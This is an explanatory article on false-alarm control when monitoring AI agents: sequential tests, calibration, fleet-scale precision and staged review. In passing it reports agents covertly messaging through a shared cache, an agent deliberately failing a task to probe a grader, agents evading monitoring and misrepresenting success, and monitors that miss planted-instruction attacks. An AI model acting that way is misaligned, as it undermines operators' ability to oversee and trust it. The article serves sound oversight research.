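| 20 | 100 | 99% | 5% |

With two metrics per group, about five of the 100 groups contain a false finding, as the 5% level allows. But the rule selects only about ten groups, including all five of these, so half of the selected groups contain an error. Testing at the adjusted level of about 0.5% would bring that share back to 5%. Groups of 100 metrics show no bias only because nearly all of them have at least one p-value below 0.05, so the rule selects almost every group.

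### Choosing hospitals to inspect

The English hospital regulator used combined scores to decide where to send inspectors and tested the results against random inspections. From 2005–06, each trust had to declare publicly whether it met a set of core standards. The regulator checked these declarations against existing data, which by 2007–08 came to more than 1,700 items from 35 organisations. It converted each item into a Z-score and combined the scores relevant to each standard.

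Many items measured nearly the same thing, so a plain average gave too much weight to whatever had the most items. Spiegelhalter and colleagues explain that the ideal weights require inverting very large correlation matrices, which the regulator's software couldn't do. It first used the plain average, scaled to allow for correlation, but found that independent items had little influence. The statisticians then proposed a simpler weight for each item:

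*w*ᵢ = 1 / (sum of item *i*'s correlations with all items, including itself)

Negative correlations count as zero. The combined score is the weighted sum divided by its standard deviation, which also takes the correlations into account.

Suppose a standard has ten items that are exact copies and one that is independent of them. Each copy gets a weight of 0.1 and the independent item gets a weight of 1, so the ten copies together count as much as the independent item. If the copies all score zero and the independent item scores 3, the combined score is 2.1, compared with 0.3 for the plain average.

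Unrelated items can still dilute an abnormal one despite the weights. The regulator had 154 items for nine safety standards at acute trusts, or about 17 per standard. If 17 items are uncorrelated and only one is abnormal, with a score of 3, the combined score is 0.7. A more extreme value might not raise the combined score, because the statisticians suggest capping each item's score at 3 so that no single item dominates.

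For each standard, analysts considered the combined score, the trust's declaration and a judgement of how reliable and relevant the data were. They then ranked trusts by how many standards they suspected each trust of failing without declaring it. Inspectors visited the top 10%, plus a random sample of the others.

In 2006, inspectors overturned 26% of the declarations they checked in the high-risk group and 13% in the random group. Spiegelhalter and colleagues take these figures from an earlier evaluation by Bardsley and colleagues, who found the difference statistically significant. Combining the data clearly helped, although inspectors upheld nearly three quarters of the declarations they checked in the high-risk group.

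The random inspections also give a rough idea of how much the scores missed. If the random sample was typical of the other 90% of trusts, and inspectors checked equally many declarations at each trust, the high-risk group accounted for only about 18% of all wrong declarations. When random inspections found problems with a standard, the regulator's analysts took this into account in choosing the data for the next round. An operator could improve its alerting in the same way by regularly examining a few randomly chosen servers in groups without alerts.

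## False-alarm control within a single AI agent's run

The multiple-comparisons problem also arises when software checks a single stream repeatedly, as when it monitors an AI agent. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, such as searching the web or running code, and a run is its full sequence of actions on one task. After each step, a second model called a verifier can score how likely the run is to succeed. If the score is low, the operator may stop the run or ask a person to review it. A false alarm here is an alert on a run that would have succeeded.

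### Fifty chances to cross a threshold

Suppose a successful run has a 1% chance of scoring below a fixed alert threshold at each step. If the scores are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 50 steps is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%.

Scores within a run are rarely independent because the verifier rereads the same history at each check. Without independence, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. Cho and Sun (2026) prove in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* that a misleading result is still certain to occur eventually if each check has at least some fixed, nonzero chance of producing one, regardless of earlier results.

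To limit the chance of any false alarm in a 50-step run to 5%, the Bonferroni correction would allow a 0.1% chance at each step. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) uses this correction as its baseline for systems with a fixed number of steps. But operators seldom know in advance how many steps an agent will take, and the correction is stricter than necessary when successive scores are nearly the same.

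### A likelihood ratio from past runs

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, first released in December 2025, turn the scores into a test that allows for repeated checking. After step *t*, they calculate

*M*ₜ = *p*₀(*S*₁, …, *S*ₜ) / *p*₁(*S*₁, …, *S*ₜ)

Here *S*₁ to *S*ₜ are the verifier's scores so far, *p*₀ is their probability density among failed runs, and *p*₁ is their density among successful ones. A ratio of 20 means these scores are 20 times as likely in a failed run.

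Nobody knows these densities, but past runs with known outcomes are enough to estimate the ratio. For each step, E-valuator trains a simple classifier that takes all the scores up to that step and estimates *g*, the chance that the run will succeed. By Bayes' rule,

*M*ₜ = [(1 − *g*)/*g*] × [π/(1 − π)]

where π is the share of past runs that succeeded. The table applies this to an invented run by an agent that succeeds 60% of the time.

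| Step | Estimated chance of success, *g* | Odds of failure, (1 − *g*)/*g* | Ratio *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 45% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 30% | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 12% | 7.3 | 11 |
| 5 | 6% | 15.7 | 23.5 |

If the ratio were exact, it would be an e-process on successful runs, meaning its average would be at most one whenever the operator stops. A threshold of 1/α would then limit the chance of a false alarm to α, however many steps the run takes. For a 5% limit the threshold is 20, so the alert in the table comes at step 5.

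### Setting the threshold on whole runs

The ratio is an estimate, so its average on successful runs may exceed one. E-valuator therefore sets its threshold from data. It trains the classifiers on half of the calibration runs, then bases the threshold on the highest ratio that each successful run in the other half reaches at any step. A new run raises an alert only if its highest ratio is above the threshold, so all the checks in a run amount to a single comparison. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes the same approach for robots.

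For a 5% false-alarm limit, Sadhuka and colleagues choose a threshold that successful runs cross with probability at most 4.5%, and they allow a 0.5% chance that an unlucky calibration set makes the threshold too low. This method needs at least 116 successful runs in the second half of the data. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and E-valuator never raises an alert. With 200, the threshold is the second-highest of the 200 runs' maxima, which only about 1% of new successful runs would cross on average.

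The same procedure works for any score, including the verifier's raw score, because the false-alarm guarantee comes from the maxima. The purpose of the likelihood ratio is to detect more failures.

### Tests on six datasets

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on mathematics problems and question answering. They calibrated it on 20% of the runs in each dataset and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 50 random splits. The verifiers' scores separated successful runs from failed ones only weakly. The table reports this separation as AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

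| Dataset | Agent | Verifier | AUC | Did a 1/α threshold stay within its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (mathematics) | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.60 | yes |
| MATH (mathematics) | Claude Sonnet 4 | process-reward model | 0.69 | no |
| AIME (mathematics) | Claude Sonnet 4 | process-reward model | 0.62 | no |
| HotpotQA (general questions) | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.65 | no |
| MedQA (medical questions) | OctoTools | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.70 | yes |
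| MMLU-Pro (general questions) | Claude Sonnet 4 | process-reward model | 0.59 | no |

A process-reward model is trained to judge individual steps of reasoning. The last column refers to a baseline that applied the theoretical threshold to the estimated ratios, with a randomly lowered threshold at the final step. This baseline exceeded its false-alarm limit on four of the six datasets, which shows how much the estimation errors matter. E-valuator stayed within its limit on all six.

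The other baselines used the verifier's score directly. One raised an alert if the score, read as a chance of success, fell below α. Another first recalibrated the scores so that, for example, about 30% of runs with a score of 0.3 succeeded. A third took its threshold from the maxima of successful runs, as E-valuator does. The results for HotpotQA with a 40% limit show the trade-off:

| Method | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failed runs detected |
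|---|---|---|
| Raw score below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Likelihood ratio, 1/α threshold | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score, threshold from run maxima | 12% | 36% |

Recalibrated scores also exceeded the limit in some tests, including on MATH at 50%. Sadhuka and colleagues use an example to show how this can happen even when scores are accurate. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 runs each have a 0.5% chance of success and the other 100 each have a 50% chance, and the scores match these chances. About 50 runs succeed in each group, so an alert on every score below 1% flags about half of all successful runs.

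E-valuator also stopped failing runs earlier. On MATH with a 30% limit, it took 5.5 steps on average, while the baselines took at least 6.8. It was less impressive at saving tokens (the units of text that a model processes). At one setting on MATH, the agent used 84% of its usual tokens, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would save as many tokens and give about 48% accuracy. The best result was on another dataset, where the agent kept up to 90% of its accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

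A few hundred calibration runs were generally enough, but results on MATH varied more with 100. If 57% of those 100 runs succeed, only about 28 successful runs are available for setting the threshold, and E-valuator cannot raise any alerts for limits below about 15%.

### An outside comparison

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared E-valuator with a single calibrated threshold on the raw score. They monitored solutions to MATH problems by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90%, and a small Mistral model, which solved 26%. With a 1/α threshold, E-valuator exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on the Mistral model. With a threshold set from run maxima, it stayed within its limits, but it detected about as many failures as the simple threshold and raised its alerts later.

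This contradicts the earlier finding that a threshold on the raw score misses many more failures. The difference may come from the verifier. Schirmer and colleagues used a newer process-reward model, and the likelihood ratio adds less if the latest score already reflects most of the history. The verifier mattered more than the statistical method in one of their tests. With a 30% limit on the Mistral model, monitors detected more than 90% of failures using the process-reward model but about half using the Mistral model's own confidence in its words.

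### Longer runs and other decisions

E-valuator's evidence comes mostly from short runs. Its classifier for step 300 would have 300 scores as inputs and perhaps only a few hundred runs to learn from. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with a small neural network that updates one summary of the run after each step. They set its alarm threshold from the highest score in each successful run, with a 10% limit on false alarms. The table shows the results for the version that predicts whether a run will eventually fail.

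| Benchmark | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failed runs detected | Average share of the run left at the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 9.1% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench | 10.8% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 10.1% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 10.9% | 88% | 62% |

Undetected failures count as zero in the last column. Versions that predict failure within a set number of steps had false-alarm rates of about 7% to 13%. Some exceeded the 10% limit because it holds only on average over possible calibration sets.

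Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, monitored a coding agent with seven rules learned from past runs, based on events such as repeated failed actions. Each step where a rule applies adds evidence of failure, and the monitor can stop a run from step 50 onwards. It stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and three of 22 successful ones, and saved 34% of the tokens. The 13.6% false-alarm rate is very uncertain because only 22 runs succeeded, and its 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 35%. About 91% of the stopped runs were real failures, but mainly because the agent failed on 82% of its tasks. If the agent failed on only 5% and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, about 10% of the stopped runs would be real failures.

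Cho and Sun study the opposite decision, which is when to release an answer. Their agent makes ten successive attempts at a programming problem, which creates ten chances to accept a wrong program. They compare each attempt's score on 30 visible tests with the scores of 170 wrong programs that had scored well. Because 24 of those programs passed every visible test, even a perfect score has a p-value of 25/171, or 0.146. A single attempt therefore can't justify release at a 10% limit, but evidence accumulated over several attempts can.

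With that limit, the method released no answers on the 30 problems the agent never solved, and released an answer on 77% of the 148 the agent solved at least once. A rule based on the model's confidence released wrong answers on 77% of the unsolved problems. Accumulated evidence can still mislead if the agent repeats a mistake. On one problem, the agent's wrong programs kept passing 29 of the 30 visible tests, and the evidence for release grew by about 19% per attempt. At that rate, it reaches 5.5 after ten attempts, enough for release at a 20% limit, although the later attempts add little new information.

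### What a 5% limit covers

E-valuator guarantees that a single new successful run has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alert, if that run and the successful calibration runs are independent draws from the same distribution. A million successful runs can therefore produce about 50,000 false alarms. The runs all share one threshold, so an unlucky calibration set affects all of them.

The family of tests covers a single run, even if the operator cares about whole tasks. If an agent makes ten independent attempts at a task, all of which would succeed, a 5% limit per run allows a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) instead calibrates on whole tasks, using the highest score across each task's safe attempts.

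The guarantee also does not ensure that the monitor detects anything. Gao tested monitors that read an agent's internal activations to predict whether it would follow malicious instructions planted in its data. One had an AUC of 0.92, but with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm limit, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions.

### When the model, tools or tasks change

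A change to the agent can alter the scores of successful runs. A new model might take 50 steps where the old one took 10, which gives each run more chances to reach a high ratio. A new tool might produce correct but unusual steps that the verifier may score poorly. Even without an update, an agent's actions can lead it into situations missing from the calibration data, a problem that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists as open.

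A change in user tasks alone may push a monitor's false-alarm rate above its limit. Gao used 100 calibration cases to set thresholds intended to limit false alarms to 10%, then applied them to the same agent on different user tasks. Two of the monitors raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of 75 test cases. Gao calculates that a rate of 18.7% or more would have a probability of about 0.2% if the test cases came from the same distribution as the calibration cases.

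Small mismatches can also add up over a run. For their own method, Cho and Sun prove that the error limit grows from α to at most

α(1 + *M*ε)^*T*

where *T* is the number of steps, ε is the largest mismatch at any step between the actual and assumed distributions of p-values, and *M* is here the most that one step can multiply the evidence. If ε is 0.01 and *M* is 2, a 5% limit becomes 6.1% after ten steps and 13.5% after 50. After 200 steps the formula gives more than 100%, so nothing is guaranteed.

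The direct remedy is to recalibrate after each change, but E-valuator with a 5% limit then needs at least 116 new successful runs to set the threshold, plus others to train the classifiers. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests monitoring the score for lasting departures from its usual behaviour, and recalibrating or falling back to another system when one appears.

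An operator can also check the calibration by counting alerts among recent successful runs. With a 5% limit on false alarms, 200 such runs should produce about ten alerts or fewer, and 20 would be strong evidence that the calibration no longer holds. This check fails if the operator stops every flagged run, because nobody learns which of them would have succeeded. Letting a random sample of flagged runs finish, if it is safe, would supply the missing outcomes.

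## Monitoring a large population of AI agents

E-valuator limits false alarms on one run at a time, but an AI company has to monitor many runs at once. In this section's hypothetical example, a company's agents complete a million runs a day. Software measures 20 behaviours in each run, such as whether the agent changed files outside its task, and tests each measurement separately. Ten of the day's runs contain a real fault, and the tests detect 80% of those.

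### Twenty million tests a day

Checking a million runs for 20 behaviours each takes 20 million tests. At a false-alarm probability of 0.001 per test, the company gets 20,000 false alarms and eight true alerts a day, so about one alert in 2,500 is real. Suppose its reviewers can handle 200 alerts a day. Cutting the false alarms to 200 requires a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000 per test, and even then only about 4% of alerts are real. For half the alerts to be real, the probability has to fall to 4 in 10 million.

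These figures optimistically assume that the tests detect 80% of faults however strict the limits are. The last two columns of the table show the effect of tightening the limits when readings follow a bell curve and every fault raises one reading by 3.9 standard deviations, which gives 80% detection at the loosest limit.

| False-alarm probability per test | False alarms a day | Precision if detection stays at 80% | Detection of a fixed shift | Precision with a fixed shift |
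|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.04% | 80% | 0.04% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 3.8% | 37% | 1.8% |
| 4 in 10 million | 8 | 50% | 16% | 17% |

With the fixed shift, an alert has even odds of being real only if the false alarm probability is about 4 in 100 million, and the company then catches fewer than one faulty run a day. BH does not avoid this problem. If detection stays at 80%, a false discovery target of 50% gives 16 alerts and a cutoff of 16 × 0.5/20 million, which is again 4 in 10 million.

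With conformal p-values, a limit of 4 in 10 million also takes about 2.5 million clean runs to calibrate. The company completes that many runs in two and a half days, but it doesn't know which are clean, and checking all of them at 200 a day would take 34 years. If it skips the check, about 25 faulty runs stay in the reference set, or 1.25 per behaviour if the faults are spread evenly. A new faulty run then raises an alert only if its reading is higher than all 2.5 million in the set, including those from earlier runs with the same fault. If new and old faulty readings come from the same distribution, this alone limits detection to about 57% of new faulty runs.

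The base rate of ten in a million is an assumption, and some misbehaviour is much more common. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for Transluce, an AI research organisation. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success each appeared in around 2% of sessions. At that rate, a million runs would contain 20,000 cases of each behaviour. A single test for one of them, with a false-alarm probability of 0.001 and 80% detection, would raise 16,000 true alerts and about 980 false ones, a precision of 94%. The true alerts alone would then be about 80 times what the reviewers can handle. It makes more sense to estimate the rate of such behaviour from a random sample and correct the model than to send every case to a person.

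A measured rate also includes the measuring tool's false alarms. If a tool wrongly flags one healthy run in 1,000, the error hardly distorts a rate of 2%, but it turns a true rate of ten in a million into a measured rate of about 1,000 in a million.

### Many copies of one model

Each server in a fleet has its own disks and load, but the company's agents may all run on the same model, so an unusual instruction that confuses one agent will probably confuse the rest. Their false alarms will then bunch together, as they do on correlated servers. Suppose many customers copy the same prompt template, so that the 200 false alarms a day arrive in batches of 100, with two batches a day on average. If the batches are independent, 14% of days have no false alarms, and about one day in 19 has at least 500, far more than the reviewers can handle.

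Grouping similar alerts before review, as Meta does, helps here too, but reviewers may dismiss a real fault along with the false alarms it resembles.

An update to the model can shift the healthy readings of every agent at once. The calibration runs came from the old version, so they are no longer exchangeable with the new readings. If the update moves healthy readings on all 20 behaviours half a standard deviation closer to limits set for 1 in 100,000, false alarms rise from 200 a day to about 1,700.

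The company can avoid this by first giving the new version a small share of the traffic and recalibrating on those runs. With 1% of the traffic, the new version completes 10,000 runs a day, so collecting the 99,999 reference runs needed for a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes ten days. A limit of 4 in 10 million would take 250 days, and the company will probably have replaced the model again by then.

### Runs that end within minutes

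Most of the methods in the earlier sections assume a fixed set of streams that each last long enough to have a baseline. A CUSUM with an average run length of 190 years makes sense on a server that stays in service, but an agent's run may end after 50 steps. One remedy is to treat the whole run as a single test and set the threshold from the highest scores of past runs, as E-valuator does. Another is to define each stream by something that outlasts a run, such as a customer's account or a type of task. The rule of Lee, Chen and Li allows streams to start and end during monitoring, but it controls the false discovery rate only at fixed times. The guarantee on error over patience covers a report at the first alarm, but only for a fixed set of streams.

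When run lengths vary widely, it is also easy to calibrate an alarm threshold on the wrong population. Suppose 90% of runs take one minute and 10% take 100 minutes. Long runs then make up about 92% of the agents active at any moment, but only 10% of a day's completed runs. A threshold based on completed runs will mostly reflect the short ones. The long runs will then cause most of the false alarms, because they have many more chances to produce an extreme reading. Setting a separate threshold for each type of task reduces this problem, provided the type predicts how long a run will take.

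### Agents that affect one another

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran about 1,200 copies of an agent on an internal cybersecurity benchmark, each in its own container and not meant to communicate with the others. *Sacrifice Rational* (Henry, 2026) summarises the findings of investigations by two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research. One agent noticed that all the containers shared a package cache and that its directory names could carry messages. Within a day the agents had a message board, and over the following week it carried more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent issued 196 assignments to others.

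Treating these 1,200 runs as independent would be a serious mistake. The Bonferroni correction is valid under any correlation between tests, but it still requires the right false-alarm probability for each healthy run, and messages from other agents can change how a healthy run behaves. The result of a single run can also be misleading. Henry describes an agent that deliberately submitted a wrong answer, ending its own run, so that the others could learn how the grader worked. From the result alone, this run would look like an ordinary failed attempt.

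The natural remedy is to treat each connected group as one unit, but this requires a lot of clean data. If groups have 1,200 runs each, calibrating to 1 in 100,000 by ranking takes 99,999 clean groups, or about 120 million runs. The operator also has to know which agents are connected. They can find some of the links in logs of shared storage and accounts, but there is no statistical correction for unknown connections.

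### The cost of finding out what happened

Checking whether an alert about an AI agent is false can require reading a very long record, whereas an engineer can usually check a server alert within hours. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and some 1.2 million file fragments from the message board. They spent roughly $400,000 using AI to read this material, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, reviewing 200 alerts a day would cost around $60,000, though routine reviews need not go as deep. The investigators also had doubts about whether the AI's accounts were reliable.

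Calibration and estimates of precision both depend on knowing which runs were healthy. Random checks can find common faults but easily miss rare ones. If reviewers examine 200 randomly chosen runs and find nothing wrong, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.5% of runs are faulty. If ten runs in a million are faulty, reviewers checking 200 a day would take 500 days on average to find one.

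An operator can measure detection more easily by testing with known faults. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks among the ways the company evaluates its monitoring, along with audits of current internal traffic. Tests with known faults measure the detection rate for faults of that kind, but not the false-alarm rate or how often real faults occur.

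*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unanticipated misbehaviour from users' responses to it. This takes little effort because the user has already noticed that something went wrong. It is less useful for an agent that works unattended for hours, since people may never look at the intermediate steps.

### Rare faults and small drifts

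The invented company has so far been looking for single faulty runs. It may also want to know whether all of its agents have become slightly worse, for example a little more likely to overstate their success. Halme and Koivunen distinguish detecting changes in individual streams from detecting one change that affects many streams, and note that a large number of streams creates different difficulties and opportunities for each task.

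Suppose an update raises the readings on one behaviour by 0.01 standard deviations in every run. If the false-alarm rate is set at 1 in 100,000 per run, alarms for that behaviour go from ten a day to about 10.5, an increase nobody would notice. The average over a million independent runs, however, moves by ten standard errors. If instead the readings rise by 3.9 standard deviations in just ten runs, the average moves by only 0.04 standard errors, because averaging over a group dilutes changes in a few of its members. Strict tests on single runs, followed by review, therefore suit rare faults, while a CUSUM on the daily average suits a drift.

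With this many runs, a correlation of just 0.0001 between any two runs on the same day makes the standard error ten times as large, so the drift is no larger than an ordinary day's fluctuation. Small daily changes in the mix of tasks could cause a correlation of this size.

The company can remove most of this shared variation by keeping a random tenth of its runs on the old version of the model. Both versions then get the same mix of tasks, and the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.0033 if the remaining variation is independent. The drift equals three standard errors in one day, and a CUSUM on the daily differences would soon confirm it.

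This comparison can't detect a drift that affects both versions, such as one that follows a change to a tool they share. Repeating a fixed set of tasks every day can detect it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed evaluations alongside monitoring during training and deployment. However, a model may recognise a fixed evaluation as a test and behave differently than it would with a real user.

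Detecting a drift in the rate of a behaviour also takes a large sample. With 8,600 independent sessions, a rate of 2% has a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. To distinguish 2.1% from 2.0% by three standard errors, the company would need about 360,000 sessions before the change and another 360,000 after it, all judged in the same way.

### False alerts by coincidence

Flagging a run only if several behaviours look suspicious at once may not do enough to reduce false alarms. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, argues that this kind of rule fails when it covers a large population and many attributes. The paper is about the surveillance of people, but Pollanen says the reasoning applies to any system that screens a large collection on many unlikely indicators.

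His main example is a system that checks each person in a city of a million innocent people for 1,000 attributes, such as having been at a particular place. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute. The probability of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 × 10⁻³⁵. But the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, and there are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose 15 attributes. An innocent person has five chance matches on average and a 0.0226% chance of reaching 15, so the system flags about 226 innocent people.

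The calculation is correct, and it is a useful warning to anyone who multiplies small probabilities after seeing which attributes matched. But Pollanen also claims that beyond a critical scale "failure cannot be prevented through threshold adjustment or algorithmic refinement." His formula doesn't support this. The table applies the formula to other rules.

| Rule | Expected false alerts among a million innocent people |
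|---|---|
| 15 of 1,000 attributes | 226 |
| 20 of 1,000 attributes | 0.35 |
| 15 of 2,000 attributes | 83,500 |
| 30 of 2,000 attributes | 0.25 |
| 15 of 1,000 attributes, in 200 groups of five identical ones | 80,300 |

Raising the threshold from 15 to 20 nearly eliminates the false alerts. Pollanen concedes that precision approaches 100% as the threshold rises, but he regards this as mainly theoretical because the system also detects fewer real targets. How many it misses depends on how many attributes the targets match. Suppose the city has ten targets who match 20 attributes on average. With the threshold at 15, the system catches about nine of them and precision is 4%. At 20, it catches about five and precision is 94%. If the targets match only ten attributes on average, the higher threshold catches almost none of them and precision is only about 9%.

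The third row shows Pollanen's other main point, that a fixed threshold fails as data accumulate. In one of his examples, a border security system flags people with five matches. It starts with 100 attributes that each match 1% of the time. If the number of attributes grows by 50% a year, an innocent person has five matches on average after four years. An AI company could make the same mistake by adding behaviours to its monitor every month without revisiting the rule that combines them.

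Pollanen also rejects raising the threshold in proportion to the data, arguing that the monitored population would then have to grow at an impossible rate. But the critical population in his formula is the largest a system can screen reliably, so its growth benefits an operator whose population stays the same. In the fourth row, doubling both the attributes and the threshold cuts the false alerts from 226 to fewer than one.

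Correlation is a more serious objection because it clearly increases false alerts. In the last row, an innocent person needs chance matches in only three of the 200 groups to reach the threshold of 15. The threshold would have to be about 50 to bring the expected number of false alerts below one. Pollanen uses an approximation, not a proof, to account for correlation, and estimates that monitoring 10,000 locations across a city may provide only about 64 effectively independent attributes.

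For the invented company, requiring at least two of the 20 suspicious behaviours before raising an alarm would cut false alarms from 20,000 a day to about 190, if false alarms on different behaviours are independent. If one false alarm brings a second with it in 10% of cases, because the monitor has misinterpreted the whole run, about 2,000 a day would remain. The rule also misses every fault that affects only one behaviour.

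Pollanen's analysis of unequal exposure is also relevant to agents. He compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 people whose residents have 0.5 and 2 chance matches on average. With a threshold of three matches, the second neighbourhood gets about 23 times as many false alerts. A security firm whose agents legitimately handle malicious code could likewise get more false alerts than other customers. With the same averages, raising the firm's threshold to six would bring its false-alarm rate close to theirs but weaken detection. Pollanen accepts that separate thresholds can equalise the rates but objects that they leave the difference in exposure in place.

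### Staged review

Pollanen's model stops at the first flag, but the invented company could check its flags before acting on them. Suppose it keeps the loose limit of 0.001, which gives 20,000 false alarms and eight true alerts a day. A stronger AI model then reads each flagged run in full, dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the true alerts, leaving 200 false and 7.2 true alerts. People examine these, wrongly confirm 2% of the false ones and recognise 90% of the true ones. That leaves four false and about 6.5 true findings a day, a precision of 62%. In the earlier calculation with a fixed shift, the strictest single test had a precision of 17% and caught 16% of the faults. Staged review does better because each stage uses evidence that the previous one did not.

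*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a system of this kind, which Anthropic used to monitor a feature, launched in October 2024, that lets its Claude models operate a computer. One model compresses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. It then summarises hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and assigns the user's activity to a harm category. People review the cases that look harmful, using citations to the original interactions.

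Grouping runs by user can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. A request to click a button may be part of a software test or of a scheme to defraud advertisers, and the difference becomes visible only over many requests. Grouping also reduces the number of tests. If the invented company's million runs came from 10,000 customers, 20 tests per customer at 0.001 would give 200 false alarms a day instead of 20,000. However, a summary of a customer's hundred runs could easily obscure one bad run.

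Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the interaction summaries with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. At 96%, a report built from 300 summaries contains about 12 that are not accurate enough, so reviewers have good reason to check the citations.

Sumers and colleagues also told the system to flag clearly harmful use that its instructions didn't list, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Open-ended flagging has no definite number of tests, so corrections such as Bonferroni and BH can't be applied, and the operator has to measure precision directly. Anthropic measured precision and recall (the share of real violations that the system flagged) against human judgements, but the post gives neither figure. It also doesn't report how many interactions the system processed, how many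 users it flagged or how many cases people reviewed.

OpenAI's system has more stages. In October 2026, OpenAI described four automated layers before the human response: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, so running it on all traffic takes very little compute, while an agent that investigates a case takes much more.

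### When the stages make the same mistakes

The 62% precision in the example depends on the AI reviewer clearing 99% of the first test's false alarms. If the company measured the 99% on ordinary healthy runs, it is probably too high, because the first test raises false alarms on unusual runs. A second model may misjudge the same runs, especially if it comes from the same family or had similar training.

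Suppose both stages misread the same 10% of the first test's false alarms. The AI reviewer then passes on those 2,000 and 1% of the other 18,000, a total of 2,180 false alerts. People can examine only 200 alerts, and a random 200 include fewer than one true alert on average. The people examining them produce about 0.6 true and four false findings a day. Precision falls from 62% to 13%, and the share of faults found falls from 65% to 6%. If the reviewer would wrongly flag 1% of all healthy runs, this overlap corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.03 between the two stages' errors.

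People who rely on a model's summary can also repeat its mistakes. Anthropic's reviewers first read a summary of a user's activity. If they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others, which helps guard against misleading citations. But if the summary looked innocent, they had no reason to read further, so recall measured against their judgements doesn't account for violations that the summary left out.

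An operator can make shared errors less likely by giving the stages different evidence, such as internal activations for one and a log of the agent's actions for another. The operator should also measure each stage on the runs that the previous stage flagged. Shared misses are much harder to find than shared false alarms, which become obvious once thousands of them reach the reviewers. In the original example, the AI reviewer wrongly clears 0.8 faulty runs a day, along with about 19,800 healthy ones. Someone who rechecked 20 of the cleared runs every day would find a faulty one about once every three years.
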